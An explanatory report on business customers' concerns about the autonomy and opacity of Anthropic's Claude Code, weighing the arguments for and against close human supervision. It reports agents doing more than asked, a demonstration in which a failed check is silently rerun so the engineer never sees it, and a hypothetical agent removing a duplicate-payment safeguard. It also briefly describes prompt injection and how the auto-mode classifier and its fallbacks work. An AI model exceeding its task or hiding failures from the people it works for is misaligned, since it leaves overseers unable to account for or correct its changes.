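# Business customers' unease over the autonomy and opacity of Anthropic's tools

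## What customers told Parmy Olson in London in May 2026

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, also makes Claude Code, a programming tool that reads, edits and runs a company's code, often with little help from the person who set the task. In *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, a Bloomberg column of 27 May, Parmy Olson (2026) reported that some business customers at an Anthropic developer event in London worried about how much Claude Code did on its own, and that one had noticed how little of its working it now showed. Anthropic replied that the product was secure but that the company had explained the security badly. The dispute concerns autonomy, meaning how much a tool does without a person starting, approving or checking each step, and opacity, meaning how little a user can see of what it did and why.

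### How Claude Code works

An ordinary chatbot returns text, and the reader decides what to do with it. Claude Code is an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, files or web services. If a developer asks it to fix a fault in a web page, the model searches the code for the cause, edits a file, runs the tests and reads any error message. It keeps editing and testing until the tests pass or it gets stuck.

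Lee (2026), in *How shifting risk to users makes Claude Code more powerful*, explains the tool to non-programmers. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 as a text-based program for the command line, the typed interface that programmers use daily and many other people find intimidating. It proved useful for much more than programming. For example, the political writer Matt Yglesias, who is not a programmer, had it write the scripts to analyse a large social survey. Lee attributes the difference between Claude Code and a web chatbot more to a philosophy of risk and responsibility than to any single feature. Users accept more of the risk and get a more powerful tool in return. By February 2026 Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Anthropic figures cited in Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026).

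A person would normally step in at two points. During the work, Claude Code can show a permission prompt, asking the user to approve an action, such as running a command, before it proceeds. At the end, someone reviews the pull request, a proposed code change, before it joins the main codebase. The developer answers the permission prompts in manual mode, but in auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks actions instead, and the developer may not look at anything until the pull request is ready.

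### The event

Anthropic held its Code with Claude conference outside San Francisco for the first time on 19 May 2026, in London. Anthropic's *Code with Claude London* (2026) lists 24 recorded talks, some by customers such as Spotify. To meet demand, the company added a second day on 20 May for independent developers and early-stage founders, according to that day's page, also titled *Code with Claude London* (2026). Nolan (2026) covered the opening for Fortune in *Anthropic lands in London as AI-powered coding—and the anxieties around it—go mainstream* and found the venue heavily oversubscribed, with a crowd of large-company staff, startup workers and Claude enthusiasts.

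Much of the keynote was about agents that need less attention. In *Code with Claude London 2026* (2026), Sozai's machine transcript of the keynote, Lisa Crofoot, a product manager on Anthropic's research side, measured progress by how long a model can work before it loses track of the task. A year earlier, models could work for minutes. Now most users had agents that ran for hours, and Crofoot expected later models to run continuously and know what to do without being told. A manager who used to ask Claude for a project update would instead ask it to keep the project on track for the week. Crofoot also conceded that Claude "sometimes does more than you asked for". In *What did I learn at Code w/Claude London?*, the blogger fffej, who attended, recalled that almost every Anthropic speaker said "we're on an exponential", and that the length of task a model can finish unattended was among the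 things said to be growing exponentially.

Cat Wu, then head of product for Claude Code, described the same change from a user's point of view. The year before, Wu had read every edit and permission prompt. Wu told the audience that "most of us" were now running auto mode and checking in once Claude had tested its changes and had a pull request ready.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, then demonstrated it on a fictional payments company. Claude added refunds to a merchant's dashboard, opened the dashboard in a browser, triggered a refund, saw a window close too early, found the cause and fixed it. Cherny then showed that this was one of many sessions running side by side. Nobody had typed the request that started the session. A routine, which is a standing instruction that starts Claude Code on a schedule or when an event occurs, had picked up an issue that a colleague found overnight.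 Another feature watched the pull request and reran an automatic check that had failed because of a network timeout. Cherny said the engineer who owned the pull request would never see the red cross that marks a failure.

Most of the room presumably saw this as one less chore. A bank's auditor might object to it, since the engineer is responsible for a change without knowing that one of its checks failed. The failure here was harmless, and Cherny added that on Claude Code's own codebase the team tells Claude to fix the root cause instead of just trying again.

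Olson wrote of demonstrations in which tens or hundreds of agents worked for hours unprompted. The keynote presenters gave no such number for Cherny's parallel sessions, but they said that Spotify, a customer, uses a fleet of agents for code migrations and merges more than a thousand of their pull requests a month. In another demonstration, an agent had some commercial discretion at a fictional company called Counter. It followed an experiment on a sign-up page, declared one version the winner, prepared the pull request to remove the loser and told the staff in their chat channel. It then pointed out another problem with the page and asked whether to start on it. The presenters praised both the agent's decision to act on the experiment without asking and its decision to ask before starting on the second problem.

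The same day, Anthropic announced new controls for Managed Agents, its service on which businesses build their own agents. Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude London 2026* (2026) describes self-hosted sandboxes. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. In a self-hosted one, the agent's commands run on infrastructure the customer has chosen, under the customer's own network rules and audit logs, while the loop that directs the agent stays on Anthropic's machines. Another feature, MCP tunnels, lets agents reach a company's internal systems without exposing them to the public internet. Nolan read the controls as a possible attempt to calm executives' nerves about ungoverned AI. They give customers a good deal of control over where an agent works and what it can reach. They are less useful for finding out which person decided on a given step,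 although audit logs would help to reconstruct what happened.

### What Olson reported

The most substantial complaint came from a developer at a Wall Street bank, who feared losing the chain of accountability and wanted more levers. A bank that changes its payment software may have to say afterwards who requested, wrote, checked and approved the change. If a developer answers every permission prompt, a person has approved each action. In auto mode, a classifier makes those decisions instead. With a routine, no person starts the job either, so the pull request is the last point at which somebody has to put their name to the work. People are doing less of the work at that stage too. Wu presented a review product that sends a team of agents through each code change to look for serious bugs, and said that every team at Anthropic used it. In fffej's account of another talk, Anthropic has Claude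 check for style, obvious bugs and departures from the specification, and leaves legal concerns, high-risk changes, trust boundaries and questions of product taste to people. A bank could divide the work the same way, but it would still have to decide which of its changes are high-risk, and many of them may be.

Nolan's reporting supports the bank developer on this point. Startup engineers at the event told Nolan that they used Claude Code and similar tools every day and were mostly happy, though some complained about recent performance problems and Anthropic's response to them. Customers from large companies were more hesitant. Some had embraced the technology, but others described a slower rollout and were unsure what to automate, where they needed a human in the loop and what they could safely hand over. Nolan thought these questions were much more pressing in heavily regulated sectors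 such as health care and banking. Two journalists therefore heard much the same worry from the same sort of customer at the same event, which makes it less likely that Olson had just met one unusually nervous person.

Other developers told Olson that their new distance from the work unsettled them. This may be separate from the bank's complaint, since the column does not make clear how much of their unease was about safety. A developer can miss writing code and still think the result is well supervised, or be glad to stop typing and still worry about what the agent has changed. Cherny, talking to Nolan, recognised the loss of craft but was relaxed about it. Some of the Claude Code team still write code by hand at weekends because they miss it, and Cherny compared this to buying vegetables at a farmers' market. That may reassure developers who miss writing code, but it does not help those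 who feel too far from the code to vouch for it.

The evidence on opacity is thinner. One developer had noticed that Claude Code now hid the model's step-by-step reasoning by default, though users could still display it. Olson observed that the coders there did not seem to mind. Their indifference does not prove the reasoning text worthless, since people who had already stopped reading it would hardly miss it. But the column contains only one developer's observation on this point and no sign of a general grievance.

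Wu answered that the system was "incredibly secure" and that Anthropic had failed to communicate this well enough. That only partly addresses the bank developer's concern. Security is about whether an agent, or an attacker who gets control of one, can do damage, while accountability is about whether someone can explain a change afterwards and answer for it. An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still make a change that nobody can account for. Wu's answer was stronger on the controls the bank wanted. If they already existed and the developer had not heard of them, poor communication was the problem, and better documentation would partly fix it.

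Wu's last day at Anthropic was 30 October 2026, and Infobae reported that the company had confirmed the departure. In a farewell message, Wu recalled that most users had at first approved every permission by hand, and said they now usually trusted Claude's judgement and approved automatically. By December, Anthropic had made automated approval the default in Claude Code, and Wu had joined OpenAI, which sells a competing coding agent. According to Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?*, Wu described the goal there as agents that support people while leaving them in control of their work. Wu gave no reason for leaving in the farewell message, and nothing connects the move to the complaints in London.

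### How far the column goes

Olson's column is an opinion piece based on a few unnamed people. It doesn't count how many attendees shared their unease, and it says that many of them liked the tool. The audience was also unrepresentative. People who attend an Anthropic conference mostly like its products already, as Nolan remarked of the cheerful startup engineers, and firms that had considered and rejected Claude Code would have had little reason to come, so a reporter there would tend to hear too little discontent. On the other hand, a columnist looking for a theme will remember worried developers better than contented ones. It is hard to say which bias is larger. The safest reading is that the unease existed, that it was most definite among customers who answer to regulators, and that nobody in London measured how common it was.

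Usage figures do not measure unease. According to the keynote, the average Claude Code developer spends more than 20 hours a week running Claude. That shows the tool is useful, or at least that employers want their staff to use it, but a developer at a bank can use it that much and still be uneasy about it.

The developers' complaints were about Claude Code, but a reader could easily think Mythos had alarmed them, because the headline blames Anthropic's "latest AIs" and the column opens with Mythos. Mythos is the company's most capable line of models, and selected organisations had received it that spring. Olson says it was why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was so hard to get hold of and had cut short a trip to Britain that was to include a meeting with some 50 heads of large European companies. Wu, rather than the developers, linked Mythos to growing independence. Few people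 in the room are likely to have used it, since Nolan describes a release limited mainly to American partners, with European executives still eager for access.

Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism that same week, *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models*, exaggerated Olson's account. Her uneasy customers became "creeped out" in the headline and "terrified of being shut out" in the line beneath it, and the developers at some London workshops became "the company's customers" in general. The single developer who had noticed the hidden text became several, and Claude Code was now "no longer displaying" its chain of thought, the usual name for such written reasoning. That last change alters the substance of the complaint, because removing the display would take away users' choice, whereas the reasoning was only hidden by default and users could still show it by changing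 their settings.

Tangermann repeated the worry about accountability and reported Wu's reply. He judged that the reply would not reassure developers much, but quoted no developer who said so. He also attributed the mood to Anthropic's warnings about what Mythos could do to computer security, and to a speech at the Vatican in which Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company's researchers kept finding "unsettling" things inside their models. Olah spoke the week after the London event, so his speech cannot have caused the mood there.

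## The case for more human control

The customers' comments to Olson in London contain four arguments for keeping a person closer to the work. The column does not separate them, but a remedy for one may not address another. For example, a complete log of an agent's commands helps a bank explain a mistake to its regulator but does not prevent the mistake.

### Four arguments

The bank developer's concern is accountability, because a regulated firm has to be able to say who decided what. On this view, a decision needs a person who knew what the agent proposed, had the authority to refuse and can answer questions afterwards. A classifier cannot fill that role because a bank cannot discipline it for being wrong, and the person who approves a pull request may not have chosen much of what is in it. Suppose an agent tidying up payment software alters two thousand lines, and one change makes the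 software round fractions of a penny down. If a regulator asked who decided to round down, the bank would have to answer that nobody did, even though a reviewer approved the change.

Inside a firm, auditors and security staff would ask such questions. ISACA (2026), their professional association, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. When asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation, 20% did not know, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology, and 13% the head of information security. Only 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leadership or to regulators. The poll, which covered AI systems of every kind, supports the bank developer's worry. But part of the problem lies inside the customers' own organisations,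 since a bank has to decide which of its executives is responsible, whatever settings Claude Code offers.

Mistakes made during long unattended runs are also harder to find and undo. When an agent proposes one bad command, the developer can refuse it and carry on from a known state. But an agent that works for hours builds on its own early conclusions. If it misreads a database column in the first ten minutes, it may write code and tests that both rely on the misreading, so the tests will pass. Other agents may reuse the code before anyone checks it. If one action in a thousand contains an unnoticed mistake, and mistakes are independent, a run of a thousand actions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one. The rate is only an illustration, and agents do catch many of their own errors, as Claude did in Cherny's demonstration. But a person who checks only at the end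 has to find the remaining errors among far more work.

Undoing the damage may be harder still. Version control, which stores earlier states of a codebase, can restore a file, but it cannot recall an email or refund already sent to a customer. A firm would therefore want to stop a bad run early. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour, though an hour is a long time if many agents are running.

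Human programmers also build on early mistakes, sometimes for weeks, but they work more slowly and can usually remember why they did something. The argument is a good one for adding checkpoints to long runs and limiting how many agents work at once, but a much weaker one for asking a developer about every harmless command.

Supporters of more human control want to see what an agent is doing because users can correct only what they notice. Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out inactive customer accounts. If the agent says it will treat accounts with no login for thirty days as inactive, the developer can interrupt within seconds. If the screen shows only that work is in progress, the developer may not discover that assumption until hours later, in one line of a finished change. The chipmaker AMD has complained about Claude Code on similar grounds.

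TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* quotes a version of this argument from Prashanth Chandrasekar, chief executive of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He called developers' scepticism a "critical safeguard" as agents become more autonomous, and said developers need to know where an answer came from, what context informed a decision and whether they can verify the result. Their scepticism offers little protection if they have nothing to check. But a tool could provide the sources and context he asked for without printing all of the model's reasoning, and a short list of the files an agent relied on might well be more useful than pages of that reasoning.

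Finally, a customer who is content with today's controls still depends on Anthropic to keep them. A bank that adopts a coding agent will test it, write rules for its staff and approve its use. An update can then change the tool's prompts or what it shows, so that the bank's approval no longer matches the product. Hiding the reasoning text, which one developer in London noticed, was a small change of this kind, and the later move to automated approval by default was a larger one. Users can reverse a default only if they know it has changed. Administrators can lock some settings for a whole firm, which makes a large customer less exposed than a lone developer, provided the administrator keeps up with the changes.

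Other AI suppliers also change their prices and products. CIO Dive's article on a survey of IT application leaders by the research firm Gartner quoted a comment that partly blamed the lack of trust on AI vendors repeatedly changing their branding, pricing and products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic changed its policy for subscribers who ran up costs with agentic assistants, and GitHub announced usage charges on top of subscriptions to its coding assistant, Copilot.

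Dissatisfied customers can leave, and developers switch tools quickly. JetBrains, which sells programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. As ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地* (2026) reports, use of Copilot at work had fallen from 29% to 21% in a year, while use of OpenAI's Codex had risen from 3% in January to 16%. The threat of losing customers should restrain a supplier that annoys its users, but it has less force when the customer is a bank, because the bank would have to test and approve a replacement, and the new supplier could change its defaults too.

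### Large firms and startups

These arguments apply more to some customers than to others, which helps explain why Nolan found large companies at the London event more hesitant than startups. The startup engineers worried that AI might take their jobs, but thought knowing the tool was better than avoiding it. The slower large companies were still unsure where to keep a person involved, and their senior executives needed some guidance and reassurance.

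At a startup, the person who asks for a change may also review it and answer for it. Startups often have no regulator to satisfy, and fewer customers suffer if something breaks. The accountability argument therefore barely applies to them, but dependence on the supplier is still a concern. The startup engineers' main complaint, about Claude's recent performance and Anthropic's poor response, was of this kind.

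Fiona Fung, Anthropic's head of engineering, advised that companies unsure where to begin should pick their noisiest workflow, ask whether it still serves its purpose and, if it is expensive, consider whether Claude could handle it. This is sensible for a team with too many trivial alerts, but less useful to a bank, where the noisiest workflow might be fraud alerts, most of them false and a few very costly to miss. Companies following Fung's advice would choose work by how much trouble it causes, but the hesitant customers needed to choose it by how much harm a mistake would do.

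Stack Overflow's poll of 1,100 developers and other working professionals in late April 2026 found a similar contrast between industries. In fintech (technology companies that offer financial services), 55% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, compared with 31% in banking and financial services. Regulation doesn't clearly explain the gap, because retail was also at 31%, and health care, which Nolan grouped with banking as highly regulated, was at 36%. Some of these groups must also be small, since the 1,100 respondents were spread over at least 13 industries.

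Company size does not explain the hesitation either. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) cites a technical note from August in which Uber attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to agents. Uber still has people validate some of the work and refers some decisions to engineers. A very large company can evidently delegate a great deal once it has decided where its people step in, and the hesitant customers in London had not yet decided this.

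### Olson's criticism of Anthropic

Olson also criticises Anthropic itself, arguing that the world has to trust the company more as its tools advance, while it both warns of danger and races to sell. Anthropic builds the models, tells the public how dangerous they could be and designs the safeguards, and it earns more when customers hand over more work. Customers have little means of judging whether the safeguards are good enough.

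An AI company's warnings can increase demand for its products, whatever the company intends by them. That week, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke in an Oxford lecture of a "non-zero chance" of AI killing everyone on the planet, Nolan reported. Clark also argued that commercial and geopolitical competition made it unlikely that development would slow, even if slowing might be safer. Other Anthropic leaders were about to help European chief executives adopt the company's technology, and those executives were eager for Mythos, the model that Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous.

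Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company may warn of its products' dangers and still sell them, as drug companies do when they list side effects, if its safeguards keep pace with its products. A supplier that saw dangers and kept quiet about them would treat its customers worse, and one that stopped selling would leave them to buy from competitors whose tools carry similar risks. Defenders can also point out that Anthropic restricted Mythos when it could presumably have sold it widely, and that it announced the self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels at the same event where customers voiced their unease.

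That condition is hard to meet, and harder if competition sets the pace, as Clark's lecture suggests, because Anthropic then has to build safeguards at a speed that its rivals partly determine. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a regulator examines the evidence before a drug goes on sale, whereas in May 2026 Anthropic largely decided for itself when Claude Code was ready. Olson's criticism does not establish that the safeguards have fallen behind, but it gives customers a reason to want checks that do not rely on Anthropic's word.

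### How common the unease is

The large surveys of 2026 covered AI tools in general, so they can show only whether the London customers' caution was unusual. The biggest, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), received 30,903 responses from 169 countries between late June and early August. Of those respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how far they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work.

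| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents | Share |
|---|---|
| When it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Few respondents to Stack Overflow's survey distrusted AI outright, and few trusted it with important decisions. The most common answer was that their trust depended on checking the output, which becomes difficult when an agent returns after several hours with a large change. Stack Overflow stresses that more than 87% had some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. But the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk work, and much of the increase probably comes from a change in the question.

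Stack Overflow recruited the respondents, who were volunteers, mainly through its own website, blog and email list. They may not represent developers worldwide, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes. Stack Overflow sells verified technical knowledge for use in AI systems, so it benefits if developers say they want answers they can check, though it does not sell a rival coding agent.

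The April poll came closer to the London complaint because it asked about autonomy. Stack Overflow found that 63% of the 1,100 respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to a system. But concern had fallen since the 2025 survey. The share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents dropped from 56% to 44%, and the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was one dropped from 57% to 47%. The poll predates Claude Code's switch to automated approval by default, so practice may have loosened since.

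Corporate technology managers were cautious too. In the Gartner survey, 75% were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones, according to CIO Dive. 13% thought their organisation had the right governance to manage agents. ISACA's respondents described looser supervision than the developers did. 36% said people approved most AI-generated actions in advance, and 20% did not know how people oversaw AI decisions. The two results may not conflict, because ISACA asked about AI across whole organisations, including uses where nobody would expect an approval prompt.

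Caution has not driven developers away from Anthropic. In the summer survey, 75% of respondents used its models and 74% used OpenAI's, but 49% wanted to use Anthropic's in 2027, compared with 32% for OpenAI's, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Claude Code was the most used agent, at 66%, in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Yet only 20% of those developing with AI used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, while 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew. Some of that gap must reflect differences in people's jobs, but one would also expect it if developers like the tool and prefer to use it where they can catch its mistakes.

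## The case for less supervision

Supporters of less supervision can agree that trust depends on checking an agent's output and still object to permission prompts, because a developer who approves hundreds of small actions has less attention left to review the plan and the finished change. The best-known supporters have worked for Anthropic, but that does not determine whether their arguments are sound.

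### Why a person might check less

Better models need less correction. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is the transcript of a July interview with Wu and Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team. When Claude Code first came out, Wu often refused permission prompts and asked whether Claude had checked a particular file. By July, Fable, a new Anthropic model, could build many features from a single prompt. The team had also cut Claude Code's standing instructions for its most advanced models by 80%, partly because fixed rules had started to get in the way. One rule required Claude to always verify interface changes, which wasted time when the user only wanted a few words replaced. Poor instructions mostly waste time, though, so removing them is a smaller step than removing checks that can prevent data loss.

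Customers also give better models longer jobs. Suppose the rate of unnoticed mistakes falls from one action in a thousand to one in ten thousand, while runs grow from a thousand actions to ten thousand. The chance of at least one mistake in a run stays at about 63%. The customer gets ten times as much work per mistake, but whoever reads the result should still expect it to contain about one.

The improvement is also uneven. Cherny's remark that coding is "solved" has been widely repeated, but in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* he limited it to the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple codebases. The model still makes mistakes on the huge, complicated codebases of customers such as NASA. A bank's old payment software is presumably more like NASA's code than Cherny's.

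Willison also pointed out that he knew from experience which tasks one model would get right, but that a new model might fail at things the old one handled. Wu's team therefore runs a stored set of tests on each new model before relying on it. Few customers can easily do the same because, as Wu said later in the interview, they tend to need a long time to build good tests.

Constant checking also tires people until they stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The 97% alone does not prove inattention, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. But paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which is consistent with fatigue.

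A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Willison, who was starting to use auto mode, told Wu that he still mostly worked without checks and felt "incredibly guilty about it". He knew the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in something it will read, such as a web page. Auto mode adds a check for users like him, which may be the best argument for it.

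Still, a tool can require fewer approvals without eliminating them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, began building but dropped when auto mode arrived. The prototype passed each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. A bank might prefer this design because a person still makes the sensitive decisions.

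Approval prompts do the most harm on long jobs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval of every file write and shell command by default. An agent that starts at 10 p.m. and asks a question at 10:05 will do nothing more until somebody answers. Prompts also hold up parallel work. In *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported from a Fortune conference in June that Cherny had managed a few hundred agents that morning and sometimes managed thousands. If three hundred agents each asked one question an hour, he would have to answer one every twelve seconds. A customer who insists on answering every prompt therefore has to give up most work of this kind. That may be worthwhile for safer payment software but not for an internal report.

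Time spent on prompts also takes people away from work they do better. Cherny told Platformer that typing code used to take up about half his day, and that engineers who no longer type it can spend more time talking to users and deciding what to build. Wu similarly told Willison that choosing the right idea mattered more now that the time from idea to product had shrunk from between six and twelve months to perhaps a week. The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this argument, since users evidently have opinions when Claude asks about something that matters.

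But judging results takes knowledge. Cherny's favourite example is Jared Sumner, who wrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript, by hand and later used Claude to rewrite it in another programming language. The rewrite took six days, against an estimated year for a human team. Lichtenberg warned companies against building a strategy on this, because Sumner is an exceptional developer who knows his own program better than anyone.

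### What Wu and Cherny want

Wu told Willison that the team was trying to move to "a world where humans don't need to be in the loop", but the practice she described was more cautious. A code owner, the person responsible for one part of the code, still reads every change to the most critical parts of Claude Code and other products, including Claude Code's standing instructions to the model. For the outer layers, the team increasingly relies on automated review alone, after more than six months of testing which files it could be trusted with. Since the tool's own maker needed that long to stop reading some of its less important code, a customer has good reason to take at least as long.

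Anthropic also wants agents to start more work on their own. Wu told Olson that the company's models were meant to become more independent and proactive over time, according to *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, Mint's reprint of the column. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's Slack channels, already does some of this. A team can tell it once to watch for bug reports, and it will then prepare a fix for each and alert the engineer who last worked on that code. By July, Claude Tag was producing 65% of the pull requests that Anthropic's product engineering team merged.

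Claude Tag depends on auto mode, which Wu said almost everyone at Anthropic used. She conceded that auto mode did not catch everything, but said it was much safer than the average human reviewer for risks such as prompt injection and data theft. Anthropic backed that claim with published tests in August. Shihipar set a higher standard in the same interview, saying that auto mode "has to be basically flawless" if Claude is to run for long periods. The higher standard matters because a firm that replaces tired developers with a more reliable classifier, then runs a hundred times as many agents, could still have more accidents than before.

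Cherny told Fortune that Anthropic had progressed through a series of bottlenecks. Once Claude was writing the code, review became the slow step, so the company had a team of Claude instances do the reviewing. Maintenance and security came next, and Claude took on much of that work too. A person still approves the code after Claude has reviewed it. Cherny did not propose removing that approval, but it could easily become the next slow step, and the case for removing it would be much like the case for the earlier changes.

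In a discussion of AI that improves itself, Cherny was asked whether he worried about how fast this was moving. He said yes and called it "one of the big risks for AI". He was not talking about a customer's payment software, but his answer suggests that worry about the pace is not limited to people unfamiliar with the tools.

### Four companies that use auto mode

Anthropic's August announcement describes a team at Adobe that uses auto mode by default, and Vorwerck spoke to staff at Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health. These accounts are good evidence that some firms work this way, but because Anthropic chose the companies and published the accounts, they don't show how many firms do, or how many tried it and stopped.

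| Company | Work handed to Claude | What people still check or withhold | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, merchandising platform team | Building and verifying price and promotional pages for more than 90 countries | Engineers review finished pull requests | No figure |
| Nuro, self-driving technology | Overnight research; all of Zhou's own coding | Engineers review the results in the morning; Zhou checks Claude's reviews of other people's code before sending them | Three pull requests from one run between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. |
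| Gusto, technology for small and medium-sized businesses | Changes across several codebases; daily notes from work tools | One cloud engineer checks each action on live infrastructure | Fewer permission requests, no figure |
| Garner Health, health-care technology | Research and implementation in a standard development process | Agents stop for information they cannot find; one manager bars them from sending messages | Staff no longer watch agents for hours, no figure |

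People at these companies keep the most control where a mistake would do the most damage. Chad Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure because "you’re still responsible for what happens". Anthropic also advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes production work.

Nuro's overnight research suits unattended agents unusually well. The agents study errors in tests of the company's self-driving software and repeatedly run experiments to raise the score. An engineer can quickly see from the score whether the night's work was useful. Another Nuro team uses the same method to reduce a program's memory use. Much of a bank's work has no such score, and a new way of handling disputed payments could pass every test and still be a bad decision.

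Garner Health may be closer to the bank's position. It made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through managed settings, which an administrator fixes for a whole organisation. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, attributed his confidence to standard workflows and to telemetry, the automatic recording of what the software does. He said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry. Garner stopped watching agents as they work but still records what they do, which is part of what an accountable bank would need.

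The reported gains are harder to judge. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but that is to be expected from a setting designed to remove interruptions. Anthropic also says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but the keenest developers may have switched first and might have shipped more anyway. A count of pull requests also shows little about their value. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic said the eightfold rise in its own code output almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because counting lines rewards volume. None of the four accounts includes a rate of faults or reversed changes, which would be more useful to a cautious buyer.

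### Security and accountability

Wu's reply to Olson was about security, whereas the bank developer had asked about directing an agent and accounting for its work.

Suppose a bank tells an agent to speed up its overnight payment run, and the agent removes a check for duplicate payments because the check takes twenty minutes. Nobody attacked the system, the agent stayed in its sandbox, and a classifier for destructive commands or leaked data would probably not have stopped it. The product was secure, but the bank still has to establish who decided that it could do without the check.

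A company can give Claude Tag its own credentials, so that it acts under its own identity instead of an employee's. Shihipar told Willison that this made its actions easier to audit. An investigator could at least separate the agent's work from a person's. But several people can steer one Claude Tag session. In an example Wu gave, she asks for a feature, a designer adjusts it and an engineer finishes it. She said the team was still working out the social side of this. Even a complete log of the agent's actions might not show which of the three wanted a particular change.

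Supporters of less supervision have a better argument, that people have always been accountable for work they did not watch. A bank manager is responsible for staff without reading every email they send. If a named person owns each part of the payment software, sets the agent's limits and accepts the result, the bank can keep its chain of accountability even when nobody watches the agent work. Anthropic's own code owners already work in a similar way, but they still read every change to the critical parts themselves. A bank that copied them would spare its staff the permission prompts but give them more code to review at the end.

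### Wu's departure

Wu announced her departure on 3 November. Infobae reported that in her farewell message she recalled guiding an early version of Claude Code for dozens of hours while it built an environment for training AI. She had not written a line of code by hand, and the experience convinced her to join the team.

In the same message, she said that people now usually trust Claude to approve actions. This is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because auto mode had been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans since 14 August. Some users will have chosen it because they trusted it, while others will just have left the setting alone.

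Shihipar had announced his departure on 24 October, saying he wanted a break, so neither of the people who made the case to Willison still works on Claude Code. It would be a mistake to read much into this. Mint notes that Wu and Cherny had already left once, in 2025, for the coding startup Cursor, and soon returned. Wu's stated goal at OpenAI is to build agents that leave people in control of their work. This is compatible with what she told Willison if control means choosing what to build and reading the critical changes, so it need not mean she has changed her mind.

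## Whether approving each action prevents harm

A permission prompt prevents harm only if somebody reads it, works out what the command would do and refuses it. Most people rarely do all three. In Anthropic's main experiment, testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while auto mode stopped about nine in ten. This is good evidence against relying on routine clicking, but much weaker evidence about the slower approval a bank requires before changing its payment software, because the experiment did not test that.

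### What happens when Claude wants to run a command

Suppose a developer asks Claude to free space on a shared server, and Claude is about to run a command that deletes a folder of old files. What happens next depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes the steps.

In manual mode, Claude can read the project's files without asking, but it needs the developer's approval for most edits, commands and network connections. When it asks to run a command, the permission prompt shows that command. The developer can tell Claude Code not to ask again about a certain kind of command, so the prompts tend to become less frequent over time.

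In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any standing rules the developer or the company has set, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. If no rule covers the action, Claude may read files and make ordinary edits in the project folder. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including the deletion. If the classifier allows the command, it runs, and the developer may never notice. If the classifier blocks it, the developer gets a notification, and Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks for permission. The developer can also approve the blocked command and retry it.

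By default the classifier stops Claude from deploying to production, mass-deleting cloud storage or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, so it would probably block this command unless the developer had clearly asked Claude to delete that folder. It also stops Claude from merging a pull request that no person has approved, which a bank's auditor should like. But it allows routine pushes straight to a project's main branch, which earlier versions blocked. A bank that wants a person to approve every change also has to protect that branch in its code repository.

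Claude Code goes back to prompting the user when auto mode's classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in one session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. A run started from a script usually has no one to ask, so the blocked action does not run and Claude continues with the rest of the work. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling Claude not to push code until they have read it, and the classifier will block actions that break those limits. Anthropic recommends a standing rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

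In the mode that skips permissions, the tool would delete the folder at once. A few prompts remain, such as one before a command that would delete the user's home directory, but neither a person nor a classifier reviews ordinary commands. Anthropic advises people to use this mode only in isolated environments, where a mistake cannot damage the host machine. So many sessions start in this mode that probably not all of them are isolated.

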